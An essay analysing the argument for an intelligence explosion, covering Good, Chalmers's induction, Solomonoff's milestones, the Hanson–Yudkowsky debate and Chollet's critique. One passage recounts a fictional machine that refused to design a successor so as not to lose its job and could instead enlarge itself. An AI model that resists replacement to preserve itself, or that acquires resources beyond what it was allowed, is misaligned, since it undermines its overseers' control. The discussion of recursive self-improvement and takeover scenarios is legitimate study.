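# Whether an intelligence explosion needs an AI better than its creators at AI research, and what refuting the argument would show

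## The argument for an intelligence explosion, step by step

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability in which each generation of systems helps to build a more capable one. The feedback loop behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research and the results make AI better at AI research. The best-known argument that this will happen starts from the premise that people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine can then design one better than any that people could have designed, including itself, and its successor can do the same.

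The statistician I. J. Good had published the idea by 1959 and gave it its classic form in 1965. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated it as a numbered argument whose premises an opponent can deny one at a time. The idea is now also a policy matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

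### Good's two versions

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, starts from a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, Good reasons, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. (Chalmers quotes the passage without the proviso.)

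If the machine out-designs every human, it can design machines better than any human could design. An explosion requires it to design a machine better than itself, which does not yet follow. Chalmers supplies the missing step. The ultraintelligent machine is itself a human design, so any machine better than every possible human design is also better than this one. The creators in Good's version are therefore human engineers at their best, and the argument works because the machine surpasses the people who made it. Good also leaves the repetition implicit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that AI1 can create AI2, which can create AI3, and so on, each better than the last at AI research, among other things.

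B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with only human-level intelligence, because having children is an easier and more usual way to make a human brain. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a human-level machine at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, though he gave no argument for the factor of two.

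Good's earlier version of the argument, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, requires much less. The machine need only be one "that is good enough", at a cost of perhaps a hundred million dollars. People can then set it to designing a better one, and at that point an explosion "will clearly occur". Good does not compare the machine with human designers there. He adds that a mechanical brain will probably be of little use until it is near a "critical size", after which the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. A machine can reach a threshold of that kind without outperforming any human.

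If "good enough" in the 1959 lecture means good enough to design a better machine, then the first step of the explosion is true by definition. But each generation has to meet a higher standard. The second machine must design something better than itself, which may well be harder than improving on the first machine, and the lecture gives no reason to think it would succeed. The 1965 passage does give a reason, at least for the first step, because its machine is better than the people who made it. That makes it the stronger argument, although it starts from a far more capable machine. Good seems to have regarded the two arguments as one idea, since in 1965 he cites the 1959 text beside the words "intelligence explosion".

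### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers begins by fixing three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is far beyond the most intelligent human, and for "far" he suggests a gap as wide as the one between that human and a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Equivalence: barring defeaters, there will be AI before long.
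2. Extension: once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
3. Amplification: once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
4. Therefore, barring defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" here means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these periods to be conservative, since most advocates of the idea had much shorter ones in mind.

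This argument is valid, meaning that nobody can accept its premises and deny its conclusion without self-contradiction. If AI comes and leads to AI+, and AI+ leads to AI++, then AI++ comes. But a valid argument is sound only if its premises are also true. This one would turn out to be unsound if AI+ arrived and a century of unhindered effort then failed to produce AI++.

"Unhindered" matters in that example because of the clause about defeaters. Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest in building a successor would all count. Good had already come across this last case in a science fiction story, where a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring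 new equipment. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters like this are the most likely thing to stop an explosion.

Chalmers deliberately defines a defeater more narrowly than as anything that would stop an intelligence explosion. Under that broader definition, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it, which hardly anyone would deny. The narrower definition leaves the argument open to refutation. If AI+ systems try to build better successors and fail because the next improvement is beyond them too, no defeater has intervened, and the amplification premise is false. Chalmers admits that the distinction is blurry in places, and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side of it.

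Chalmers gives two main arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, as far as biologists can tell, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. His argument for the extension premise relies on extendible methods. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve the method to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. Machine learning looks extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers concludes that AI will either come from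 an extendible method or soon help researchers find one.

### The amplification step as an induction

The third premise uses Good's reasoning. Chalmers defends this premise by mathematical induction, which means proving a first case, showing that each case implies the next, and concluding that the whole series follows.

Call the first AI+ "AI1", and call its creator "AI0", whether that creator is human or artificial. AI1 is more intelligent than AI0 by some amount, δ. Chalmers counts one system as significantly more intelligent than another when the difference is at least δ. The steps are then these:

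1. AI1 exists and is significantly more intelligent than AI0, its creator.
2. A system that significantly exceeds its creator can build something that significantly exceeds everything its creator could build.
3. AI0 could build AI1, since it did. So AI1 can build a system that exceeds AI1 by at least δ. Barring defeaters it does so, and the result is AI2.
4. AI2 now stands to AI1 as AI1 stood to AI0. The same reasoning yields AI3, and then AI4.
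5. Enough steps of this size amount to AI++.

Most of the argument consists of definitions and routine inferences, but step 2 makes a substantive claim. It rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising place for an opponent to resist. The thesis can fail if the gains shrink from one generation to the next. It also assumes that intelligence and skill at AI research rise together, which is a separate question.

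Step 5 depends on how intelligence is measured. Intelligence has no natural unit, and for any measure on which the steps add up to superintelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which they do not. Chalmers therefore treats δ as a ratio and defines AI++ as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, say a hundred times, on a measure that fits ordinary judgements of what counts as much more intelligent. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, because the logarithm of 100 to the base 1.1 is a little over 48. If each generation is twice as intelligent as the last, it takes seven.

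Given that calculation, the argument needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can build, over as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. This matters to the dispute because critics often take the thesis as a claim about all possible minds at all possible levels, which is hard to believe.

The induction also sets no timescale, so a sequence of 49 machines could take 49 years or 49 centuries. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds the assumption that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

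### What "better than its creators" does

Another piece of Chalmers's notation shows what the comparison with the creators contributes. Let G be skill at building AI systems, and let G′ of a designer be the highest level of G which that designer can give to a system it builds. G′ is the designer's ceiling. Now take the case in which the creators have done the best they can, so that AI1 sits exactly at their ceiling:

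G(AI1) = G′(AI0)

Suppose that AI1 is only as good a designer as its creators. The best AI they can build is AI1, so AI1 can build an AI as good as itself, but it doesn't follow that it can build a better one. Similarly, if an engineering firm has made the best engine it can and then hires a second firm of exactly the same ability, the second firm's ability gives it no reason to expect a better engine.

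Suppose instead that AI1 is the better designer. Its ceiling is then higher than theirs:

G′(AI1) > G′(AI0) = G(AI1)

It follows that AI1 can build something better than itself. This step requires no further assumption, such as extra time, larger numbers or a lucky idea that the creators missed, because the premise is that AI1 is better than its creators at AI research. Without that premise, AI1 might be able to do its creators' job but not improve on itself.

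If AI1 is a better designer than its creators, each machine can surpass the last. AI2 is a better designer than AI1, so its ceiling is higher again, and so on without end. But the gains could shrink so quickly that intelligence never passes a fixed limit, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth, continued forever, never passes one. The proportionality thesis settles how large the gains are. A critic who grants only that AI1 is better than its creators has therefore not yet granted an explosion.

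Denying that a machine will be better than its creators at AI research does not rule out an intelligence explosion. The induction uses such a machine as part of a sufficient condition. On Chalmers's premises, AI+ guarantees AI++ barring defeaters. This does not show that a machine better than its creators is necessary for an explosion. Recursive self-improvement does require AI that can do at least some AI research, since otherwise there is no loop.

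Chalmers avoids this mistake. He observes that the chain could in principle start from a system far below human level overall, as long as it could improve itself or design better systems, though he is not sure that any such system will exist. The case of the equal designer shows a gap in only one inference, because an AI that is as good as its creators at AI research, but no better, might still surpass them by some other route.

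### Possible, likely, near, infinite

People who argue about "the intelligence explosion" are often arguing about different claims. They may mean that an explosion is possible, that it is likely, that it is near, or that it goes to infinity. The evidence for and against each claim is different.

Possibility is the most modest of the four. Ord claims only this when he writes that the feedback loop might be able to produce an explosion under certain conditions. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that automating AI research could set one off. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that they do not present this as settled, since limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating research completely, or diminishing returns could halt the process or prevent it from starting. A critic who replies that an explosion is uncertain therefore agrees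 with them.

Anyone who claims that an intelligence explosion is likely has to argue that its conditions will probably hold, and how probable they must be depends on the purpose. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity* (2012), an essay on a philosophy blog, treats acceptance of the idea as a matter of degree and considers a 10 per cent chance more than enough to justify serious attention. It gives a probability of about 0.75 to the eventual creation of AI+ but no number to the explosion itself, because its author cannot estimate whether self-amplifying capacities exist or where the limits on intelligence and resources lie. The greater hesitation about the explosion seems sensible, since premises 1 and 2 could be true and premise 3 false, in which case AI+ would exist without an explosion.

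Predictions that an ultraintelligent machine is near have the worst record. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, with a range of roughly thirteen to thirty. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. Chalmers lists later forecasts, including one from 1996 by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that put the intelligence explosion in 2021. These failures count against the dates and the methods behind them, but they don't show what an ultraintelligent machine could do if it existed.

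Forecasts have since become more numerous. Dong (2026), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports that Hinton remarked in October 2026 that the idea was old but that many researchers had only recently come to think it could happen soon. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the forecasting group AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Some forecasts that sound similar are about the automation of AI research. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance at 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. An explosion would also require that the successors keep improving, and by enough.

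The claim that an explosion goes to infinity comes from a different argument, about speed. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the researchers now work twice as fast, and the third takes six months. The intervals sum to four years, by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Chalmers uses the word for Good's explosion whether or not anything becomes infinite, and he points out that the laws of physics will not allow such doublings to continue for ever. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes that a real quantity would reach infinity.

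Ord also shows that even a mathematical model of an explosion doesn't need to reach infinity. If a system's capability A grows at a rate proportional to A squared, it becomes infinite at a definite date. If it grows at the rate A log A, it eventually exceeds every exponential curve but is finite at every date. Nothing physical grows without limit, but that refutes only the claim about infinity, not the other three. Philosophical Disquisitions includes a limit in its definition, with each AI creating a more intelligent one "up to some limit of intelligence or resources". If that limit lies just above human level, there is little room for an explosion. Chalmers thinks this is improbable, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest intelligence that physics allows.

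## Better at what, and better than whom

The phrase "better than its creators" is incomplete unless it specifies the skill and the creators. The machine Good described in 1965 surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, and Chalmers's AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Recursive self-improvement depends on a narrower skill, AI research. Many people contribute to that research, so a machine that outdoes the cleverest of them may not outdo them all working together.

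### The skill that feeds the loop

Good's definition of ultraintelligence includes design skill, so the step from intelligence to design skill is trivial. But very few machines would meet the definition. A machine that was better at AI research than every living researcher but wrote poor novels would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, although it could do everything his argument requires.

For AI+ the step is not trivial, because a system might beat every human on some overall measure and still be a mediocre AI researcher. Some critics also deny that any single property should be called intelligence, or that a measure that works for people means anything when applied to machines. Chalmers answers both worries by restating the argument in terms of two capacities instead of intelligence.

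The capacity G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. H is a capacity, such as the ability to do science or to make weapons, that people care about for other reasons. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability.

With G′ again standing for a designer's ceiling, G is self-amplifying relative to the creators when two conditions hold:

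1. The creators can build something better than themselves, so that G′(creators) > G(creators).
2. Among the systems that descend from the creators, G strictly tracks G′. Whenever system *a* has more G than system *b*, G′(*a*)/G′(*b*) ≥ G(*a*)/G(*b*), and the same holds between the creators and their descendants.

Suppose the creators score 100 on G and can build a system that scores 110. That system has 1.1 times their G, so by condition 2 its ceiling is at least 1.1 times theirs, or 121. It builds a system that scores 121, whose ceiling is at least 133.1, and so on.

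H has to track G only loosely, so that a high enough level of G always brings any given level of H. H can grow more slowly than G. If a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G, and each generation raises G by 10 per cent, the rise in H will take 73 generations rather than the 49 it would take if H grew in proportion to G.

On these premises G explodes, barring defeaters, but hardly anyone outside AI research would have reason to care unless some other capacity H rose with it. AI systems might become ever better at programming AI systems and no better at solving scientific or social problems. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and considers it an open question how strong the correlations are. Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but this pattern in human brains need not hold in machines.

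Chalmers's version makes the correlation easier to believe in, because it has to hold only within one type of system that people can build, and because G can be linked to H indirectly, through the ability to build systems that have H. An AI designer that knew no chemistry might still design an excellent AI chemist. Chalmers's own example is happiness. Skill at design probably doesn't make a system happy, but it might well help the system create happy ones.

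G and H certainly don't always go together. Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) describes an early case. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had succeeded in several problem areas, but Lenat could not get it to devise good rules of thumb for its own use, so in Chalmers's terms it had some H and very little G.

The G version therefore requires less in one respect, because the first system has to beat its creators at AI research but can be ignorant of everything else. However, programming ability counts as G only if better programmers can build better programmers. If the hard part of AI research is deciding which experiments to run, a system that writes better code than its creators but chooses experiments no better than they do may face the same limit as they do.

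### Turing and the slide from intelligence to design skill

Chalmers offers one piece of historical evidence for the proportionality thesis. He writes that relatively small differences in design capacity between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is that Turing's efforts led to the computer, while an average person's lead to nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this equivocates between intelligence and design capacity. The thesis is about what greater intelligence does. The example is about what greater design capacity does. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing and much less capable of designing an intelligent system, and if so, intelligence cannot be what explains the difference. (The objection needs only a few such people, which makes it hard to resist.)

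The obvious repair is to use the G version and speak of design capacity throughout. Thorstad considers this and argues that the example then fails, because it isn't clear that the systems Turing designed had any design capacity, or that the gap in design capacity between Turing and an average person was small. Turing's achievements are evidence that the gap was enormous.

The G version avoids the charge of equivocation because its premises never mention intelligence. But it loses the Turing example, which was the evidence. Turing's machines were good at calculation, which is a kind of H, so the example at best connects a designer's G with a product's H. Condition 2 concerns the effect of a designer's G on the G of what it designs, and no fact about Turing bears on that. The remaining support is Chalmers's claim that the premises are "not unreasonable" for programming ability. That may be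 true, but it is a modest basis for expecting dozens of generations of proportionate gains.

Thorstad also complains that one example from the earliest days of computing cannot show that the thesis would hold through a long process of self-improvement. The complaint is just as strong against the G version, because it doesn't depend on which capacity the thesis is about.

### Who counts as the creator

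In Chalmers's induction, AI0 is whatever created AI1. When he restates the argument in terms of G, he writes "Let AI0 be us". "Us" could mean one programmer, a company's research staff or the human race, and the premise that AI1 is better than AI0 becomes much harder to satisfy as the group grows.

Suppose 500 people in a laboratory build a system that none of them could have built alone, and it is a better AI researcher than any one of them. If it is only somewhat better than the best of them, that is no reason to think it could build a better system alone. The induction requires the system to be able to build a better AI than its creators could, and its creators here are all 500 people working together. A machine can comfortably qualify as AI+ and still fall far short of that.

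There are at least four standards in use: one researcher, a laboratory, the whole field, and civilisation. Solomonoff used two of them in 1985, in a sequence of seven milestones lettered A to G. (His milestone G has nothing to do with Chalmers's capacity G.) Milestone A was the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College from which he dates modern AI. B is a general theory of problem solving, C is a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and D is a machine that can read almost any English text and make use of it. He compares none of these with human researchers. The comparisons begin at E:

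- Milestone E is a machine with a general problem-solving capacity near that of one human, in the fields for which its designers built it.
- Milestone F is a machine with a capacity near that of the computer science community.
- Milestone G is a machine with a capacity many times that of the computer science community.

Self-improving machines therefore arrive before any machine is as good as a single person, and F matches the field. If the field counts as the creator, only G is clearly better than the creators.

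Solomonoff gets from milestone E to milestone F by increasing the number of machines. He estimated that at most several thousand scientists and engineers were responsible for advances in computing, so about ten thousand copies of the milestone E machine would have a total capacity close to theirs. He thought building them would take not much more than ten years. This step doesn't require a machine more intelligent than the first one.

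To get from F to G he used a small model. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Spending adds researchers, who make computing cheaper. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would double the computing power per dollar every four years. He assumed that ten thousand machines, each with the power of a human brain, would eventually cost 100 million dollars, and that spending would be 10 million a year, which makes *R* equal to 0.1. With those figures, *c* becomes infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" and settled for a community at least a hundred times as large as the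 human one, which is how he reached milestone G.

The model measures the field by its total research capacity, so a *c* of 100 means a hundred times as much capacity, with no allowance for how well the researchers work together. In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff said that this had probably made F look too hard. Two scientists who talk to each other are more productive than two who work separately, even though speech is a very narrow channel. The parts of one large machine could exchange information quickly and in full detail. He concluded that he had overestimated how large a machine was needed to match the field by a factor of at least 3 to 10, and probably much more. He had also underestimated the cost of one brain's worth of hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, so the two corrections partly cancelled out.

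How close a system better than one researcher is to outdoing a laboratory or a field depends heavily on this conversion. Matching the field takes thousands of human-level systems if capacity adds up as it does among people, and fewer if Solomonoff's afterthought is right. But he gives no evidence for the size of the correction, and a large organisation of AI systems could have its own coordination problems.

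### Outpacing the rest of the world

The economist Robin Hanson set a much higher standard. He and Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion on their blogs in 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange. In Yudkowsky's usual scenario, "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team builds an AI that can reprogram itself and soon becomes vastly more capable. Hanson replied that the AI would meanwhile have to be "outcompeting the entire rest of the world".

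Hanson thought this unlikely because innovation has rarely worked that way. By his account, Edinburgh gained something from being where the Industrial Revolution began, but it didn't take over the world. Even farming spread about half through the first farmers' expansion and half through neighbours who copied and interbred with them. He imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools for improving tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

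UberTool had a real, laboratory-scale counterpart. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for intellectual work, and in 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson considers these conditions close to ideal for a takeoff. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

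Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Kaj Sotala illustrates this with numbers in his summary of the debate, in the same volume. If a team improves a tool by 50 per cent, and the tool accounts for 5 per cent of the team's performance, the team gets only 2.5 per cent better. If the tool accounts for half of the team's performance, the team gets 25 per cent better and has a much greater chance of finding the next improvement. A better word processor has little effect on its user's thinking, but an AI that improved its own thinking would be improving the part that matters most.

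The same arithmetic helps to decide whether to compare the AI with the laboratory that built it or with the whole field. If a project creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by half a per cent. More generally, if a laboratory produces a share *s* of the progress it relies on, and an AI multiplies the laboratory's own output by *k*, the overall pace rises from 1 to 1 + *s*(*k* − 1). A hundredfold improvement in the laboratory's output therefore only about doubles the pace when *s* is 1 per cent, but makes it about fifty times as fast when *s* is a half. An AI that is better than the laboratory that built it could change a great deal or very little, depending on how much of the laboratory's progress comes from outside.

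In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky put to a vote whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Hanson's standard suits that question, but it is too high for the explosion itself. A dozen laboratories could each use AI to improve AI, publish some of the results and copy the rest from one another, and capability could rise very quickly even if no single system outpaced the others combined. Hanson expected emulations of human brains to transform the economy without any one project taking over.

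It also matters which system in the sequence a standard applies to. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". Under this definition, the first system only has to be at human level, so a critic who requires it to outdo humanity is applying the standard for the last system to the first.

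### Chollet's argument from civilisation

François Chollet, who created the deep learning software library Keras, argued in 2017 that civilisation is the right standard for the first system too, and that no AI will meet it. His essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" drew a long response from Yudkowsky, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow.) The part of Chollet's argument that concerns creators, as Yudkowsky quotes it, comes to this:

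1. No individual person can build an AI more intelligent than a human.
2. Civilisation may eventually do so, because billions of brains have accumulated knowledge over thousands of years, and most of the relevant intelligence is outside any brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science.
3. A superhuman AI will be in the same position as an individual person. It will be able to develop an AI greater than itself "no more than any of us can".
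4. So AI systems will contribute to civilisation, and civilisation will go on improving AI, much as it does already.

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) help with step 2 by distinguishing intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things such as technological artifacts. However intelligent people were, they could hardly have built computers without a great deal of techne.

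In Chalmers's notation, Chollet identifies AI0 with civilisation. AI1 may then exceed every person and still fall below AI0. If so, the induction has no first case. This objection works even if the proportionality thesis is true. It also seems right about Chalmers's AI+, because the definition of AI+ doesn't guarantee that such a system can do what a civilisation does.

Step 3 is much weaker, because calling both a person and an AI "individuals" doesn't show that they have the same limits. A human brain is limited in size and speed and has to learn everything from the beginning, so it is no surprise that one person can't build an AI. An AI may have none of those limits. Yudkowsky asks why an AI with a larger and faster brain, a direct connection to its own software tools, and a specialisation in programming that people never evolved could not get more done than human civilisation.

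He then looks for a general principle that would support step 3. It would have to be roughly that no single agent can get significantly further on a problem than civilisation has after a lot of effort. Yudkowsky considers this obviously false, because civilisation put a great deal of effort into chess and then lost to IBM's Deep Blue. If the principle holds for building AI but not for chess, Chollet has to explain why.

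Chollet also claimed that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky replies with a thought experiment in which AI researchers run a thousand times faster on a computer, with access to other computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, since their computing experiments would hold them back, but 50 is still a lot. Someone who shared Chollet's view would presumably guess a smaller number. But anyone who thinks human brains don't slow AI research at all would have to believe that it would go no faster if researchers thought a thousand times as fast.

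Another problem with step 3 is that Chollet compares an AI by itself with people who have libraries, computers and the internet, which an AI researcher would have too. When a laboratory replaces its staff with an AI system, the system can read the same papers and run on the same chips, so civilisation's accumulated knowledge gives neither side an advantage. The system has to outdo the human researchers who would otherwise have used that knowledge. This is still demanding, and the people it has to outdo can include those outside the laboratory who make chips or publish new ideas, but it's much easier than rebuilding civilisation alone.

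Part of Chollet's position still holds. Someone still has to supply whatever the AI can't yet produce for itself, and if those supplies improve slowly, they may slow the whole process. That would be a reason to doubt that the loop runs fast, but it would not show that an AI can't be a better AI researcher than its creators.

### Do results in games carry over?

Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. Human players learn Go from masters and records of past games, and the original AlphaGo also started from human games. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and learned by playing against itself. According to MIRI's reply, it surpassed the best human play in three days. If a single system can surpass everything civilisation knows about Go, Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general one couldn't surpass what people know about reasoning and scientific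 investigation.

AlphaGo Zero refutes the general principle, since one counterexample is enough. It is much weaker evidence about AI research. The program outplayed its creators at Go, but their skill was building Go programs, which it could not do. It had a very high H and, so far as anyone has shown, no G. Yudkowsky himself says that the rapid progress in Go involved nothing he would remotely consider a "seed AI", his term for an AI that starts a process of self-improvement.

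Go is also unusually well suited to a machine that learns by trial and error. The rules are exact, a practice game takes little computation, and the final position determines the winner. AI research shares some of these advantages, because researchers can test many ideas on a computer and score the results automatically. But training a large model to test one idea can be slow and expensive, and a good score on a small test may not predict what happens at full scale. An AI could presumably learn the routine parts of AI research the way AlphaGo Zero learned Go, but it is uncertain whether it could learn the rest that way. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong discussion of whose predictions had been better, called game-playing AI an exception rather than the rule.

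Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, and thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine inefficiently, because speech carries so little information, and that beating a thousand brains does not take a thousand times the processing power of one. Solomonoff made the same point about scientists who communicate through a narrow channel.

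Kasparov's win over the world team is only one game, and chess favours an individual. The team's thousands of members, most of them far weaker players than Kasparov, had to agree on each move, whereas a research field can try a thousand approaches at once and keep the one that works. Kasparov had also studied the chess knowledge that other people had accumulated, so the game did not really set an individual against civilisation. It is much better evidence that an exceptional researcher could beat a badly coordinated committee than that one could beat a field.

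Thorstad uses games to argue the opposite. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) that found exponential increases in the computing power applied to chess and Go, but only linear gains in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. He takes this as evidence that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. But Elo is built so that every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and the gains look small largely because of the choice of unit. Neither side can use game ratings to settle how quickly skill at AI research would grow.

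For the induction, the creators are best understood as the people whose research the AI would replace, working together. The comparison leaves out everything that both they and the AI can use. For a system built in one laboratory, the creators are the laboratory's research staff and any outside researchers whose continuing work the AI would also have to replace. The table lists the main readings of the premise.

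| Reading of "better than its creators" | What the first system must do | What a defender of the argument must still show |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligent than the most intelligent human (AI+) | Exceed every person on an overall measure of intelligence | That intelligence brings skill at AI research, and that one such system can do the work of a team |
| Better than any person at every intellectual activity (ultraintelligent) | Exceed every person at everything, including machine design | That outdoing each person separately means outdoing them together |
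| Better than the best AI researcher | Exceed one person at AI research; it may be poor at everything else | That one such researcher, or many copies of it, can build a better successor |
| Better than the laboratory that built it | Outdo the whole research staff, with the same papers and chips | That the laboratory's own work accounts for enough of its progress |
| Better than the whole field | Exceed the computer science community; milestone F is only parity, and milestone G is about a hundred times as much capacity | That the gains continue from one generation to the next |
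| Better than the rest of civilisation combined | Outpace every other contributor to AI, including suppliers and rival laboratories | That the gains continue; domination by one project may require a system like this, but an explosion does not |

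## How an explosion could begin without a better researcher

Chalmers's induction begins with a machine that is better than somebody, on every reading of "better than its creators". If an explosion cannot start without such a machine, a critic who shows that nobody will build one has also shown that no explosion will happen. We can test whether the machine is needed by looking for an explosion that could begin with an AI at parity, meaning one only as good as its creators at AI research, or with something weaker.

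In the earlier case of the equal designer, parity led nowhere because the creators had already built the best AI they could. But suppose they haven't reached their ceiling. The AI has the same ceiling as they do, and that ceiling is higher than the AI itself:

G′(AI1) = G′(AI0) > G(AI1)

An AI that only matches its creators at AI research can build something better than itself if they had not yet built the best system they could. Similarly, if an engineering firm sells an engine while its designers still have ten years' worth of ideas, a second firm of the same ability could use those ideas to build a better one. Laboratories rarely stop because they have built the best system they ever could, so the assumption that the creators could have done better seems safe for at least the next few improvements. Chalmers makes a similar assumption in the G version of his argument, which supposes that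 the creators can build a system better than themselves.

But the creators could have built this improved system themselves. An AI at parity only lets them have it sooner, so an explosion that starts from parity must come from the speed or amount of research.

### The same skill at higher speed

Brain emulation is the simplest example of parity, because a perfect emulation is exactly as good a researcher as the person it copies. Chalmers thinks emulated brains on faster hardware might reach AI+ much sooner than people could.

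One argument holds that faster computing alone could start an explosion, with speed doubling at ever shorter intervals that sum to four years. Chalmers traces it to Solomonoff, but the artificial researchers in Solomonoff's essay become cheaper and more numerous, and the series of shrinking intervals comes from Yudkowsky. In the speed argument, each doubling takes the artificial researchers two subjective years, meaning two years' worth of thinking at whatever speed they run. Ten doublings take twenty subjective years and make the researchers 1,024 times as fast but no more skilled. Because they speed up along the way, the work fits into just under four calendar years. Human engineers who doubled computing speed every two years would also reach a factor of 1,024, but only after the full twenty years.

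In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) used the argument against Hanson, who had suggested that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that even smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that "You don't need enhanced smartness" to outpace a task's rising difficulty, however steep, if computing power doubles every two subjective years. Hanson (1996) answered the next day, under the same subject line, that computer power is not smartness and that the claim about subjective years needed a more detailed argument.

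Hanson's second point is more damaging. Suppose each doubling takes twice as much work as the last (two subjective years, then four, then eight). The researchers also double in speed each time, so every doubling takes two calendar years and nothing accelerates. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the intervals shrink by a quarter each time and sum to eight years. The series accelerates only if the work per doubling grows more slowly than the researchers' speed. Chip research itself could therefore face the rising difficulty that Yudkowsky hoped to outrun. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later marked as "obsolete" a 1996 article that made the same argument from hardware trends, and he stopped endorsing that reasoning.

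Research also involves waiting, and thinking faster doesn't make a silicon crystal grow faster. Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel reply in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) that companies complain about scarce and expensive researchers, not about the slowness of nature. It would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had run short of scientists and reached the limit on experimental speed at the same time, so extra researchers would probably find quicker experiments.

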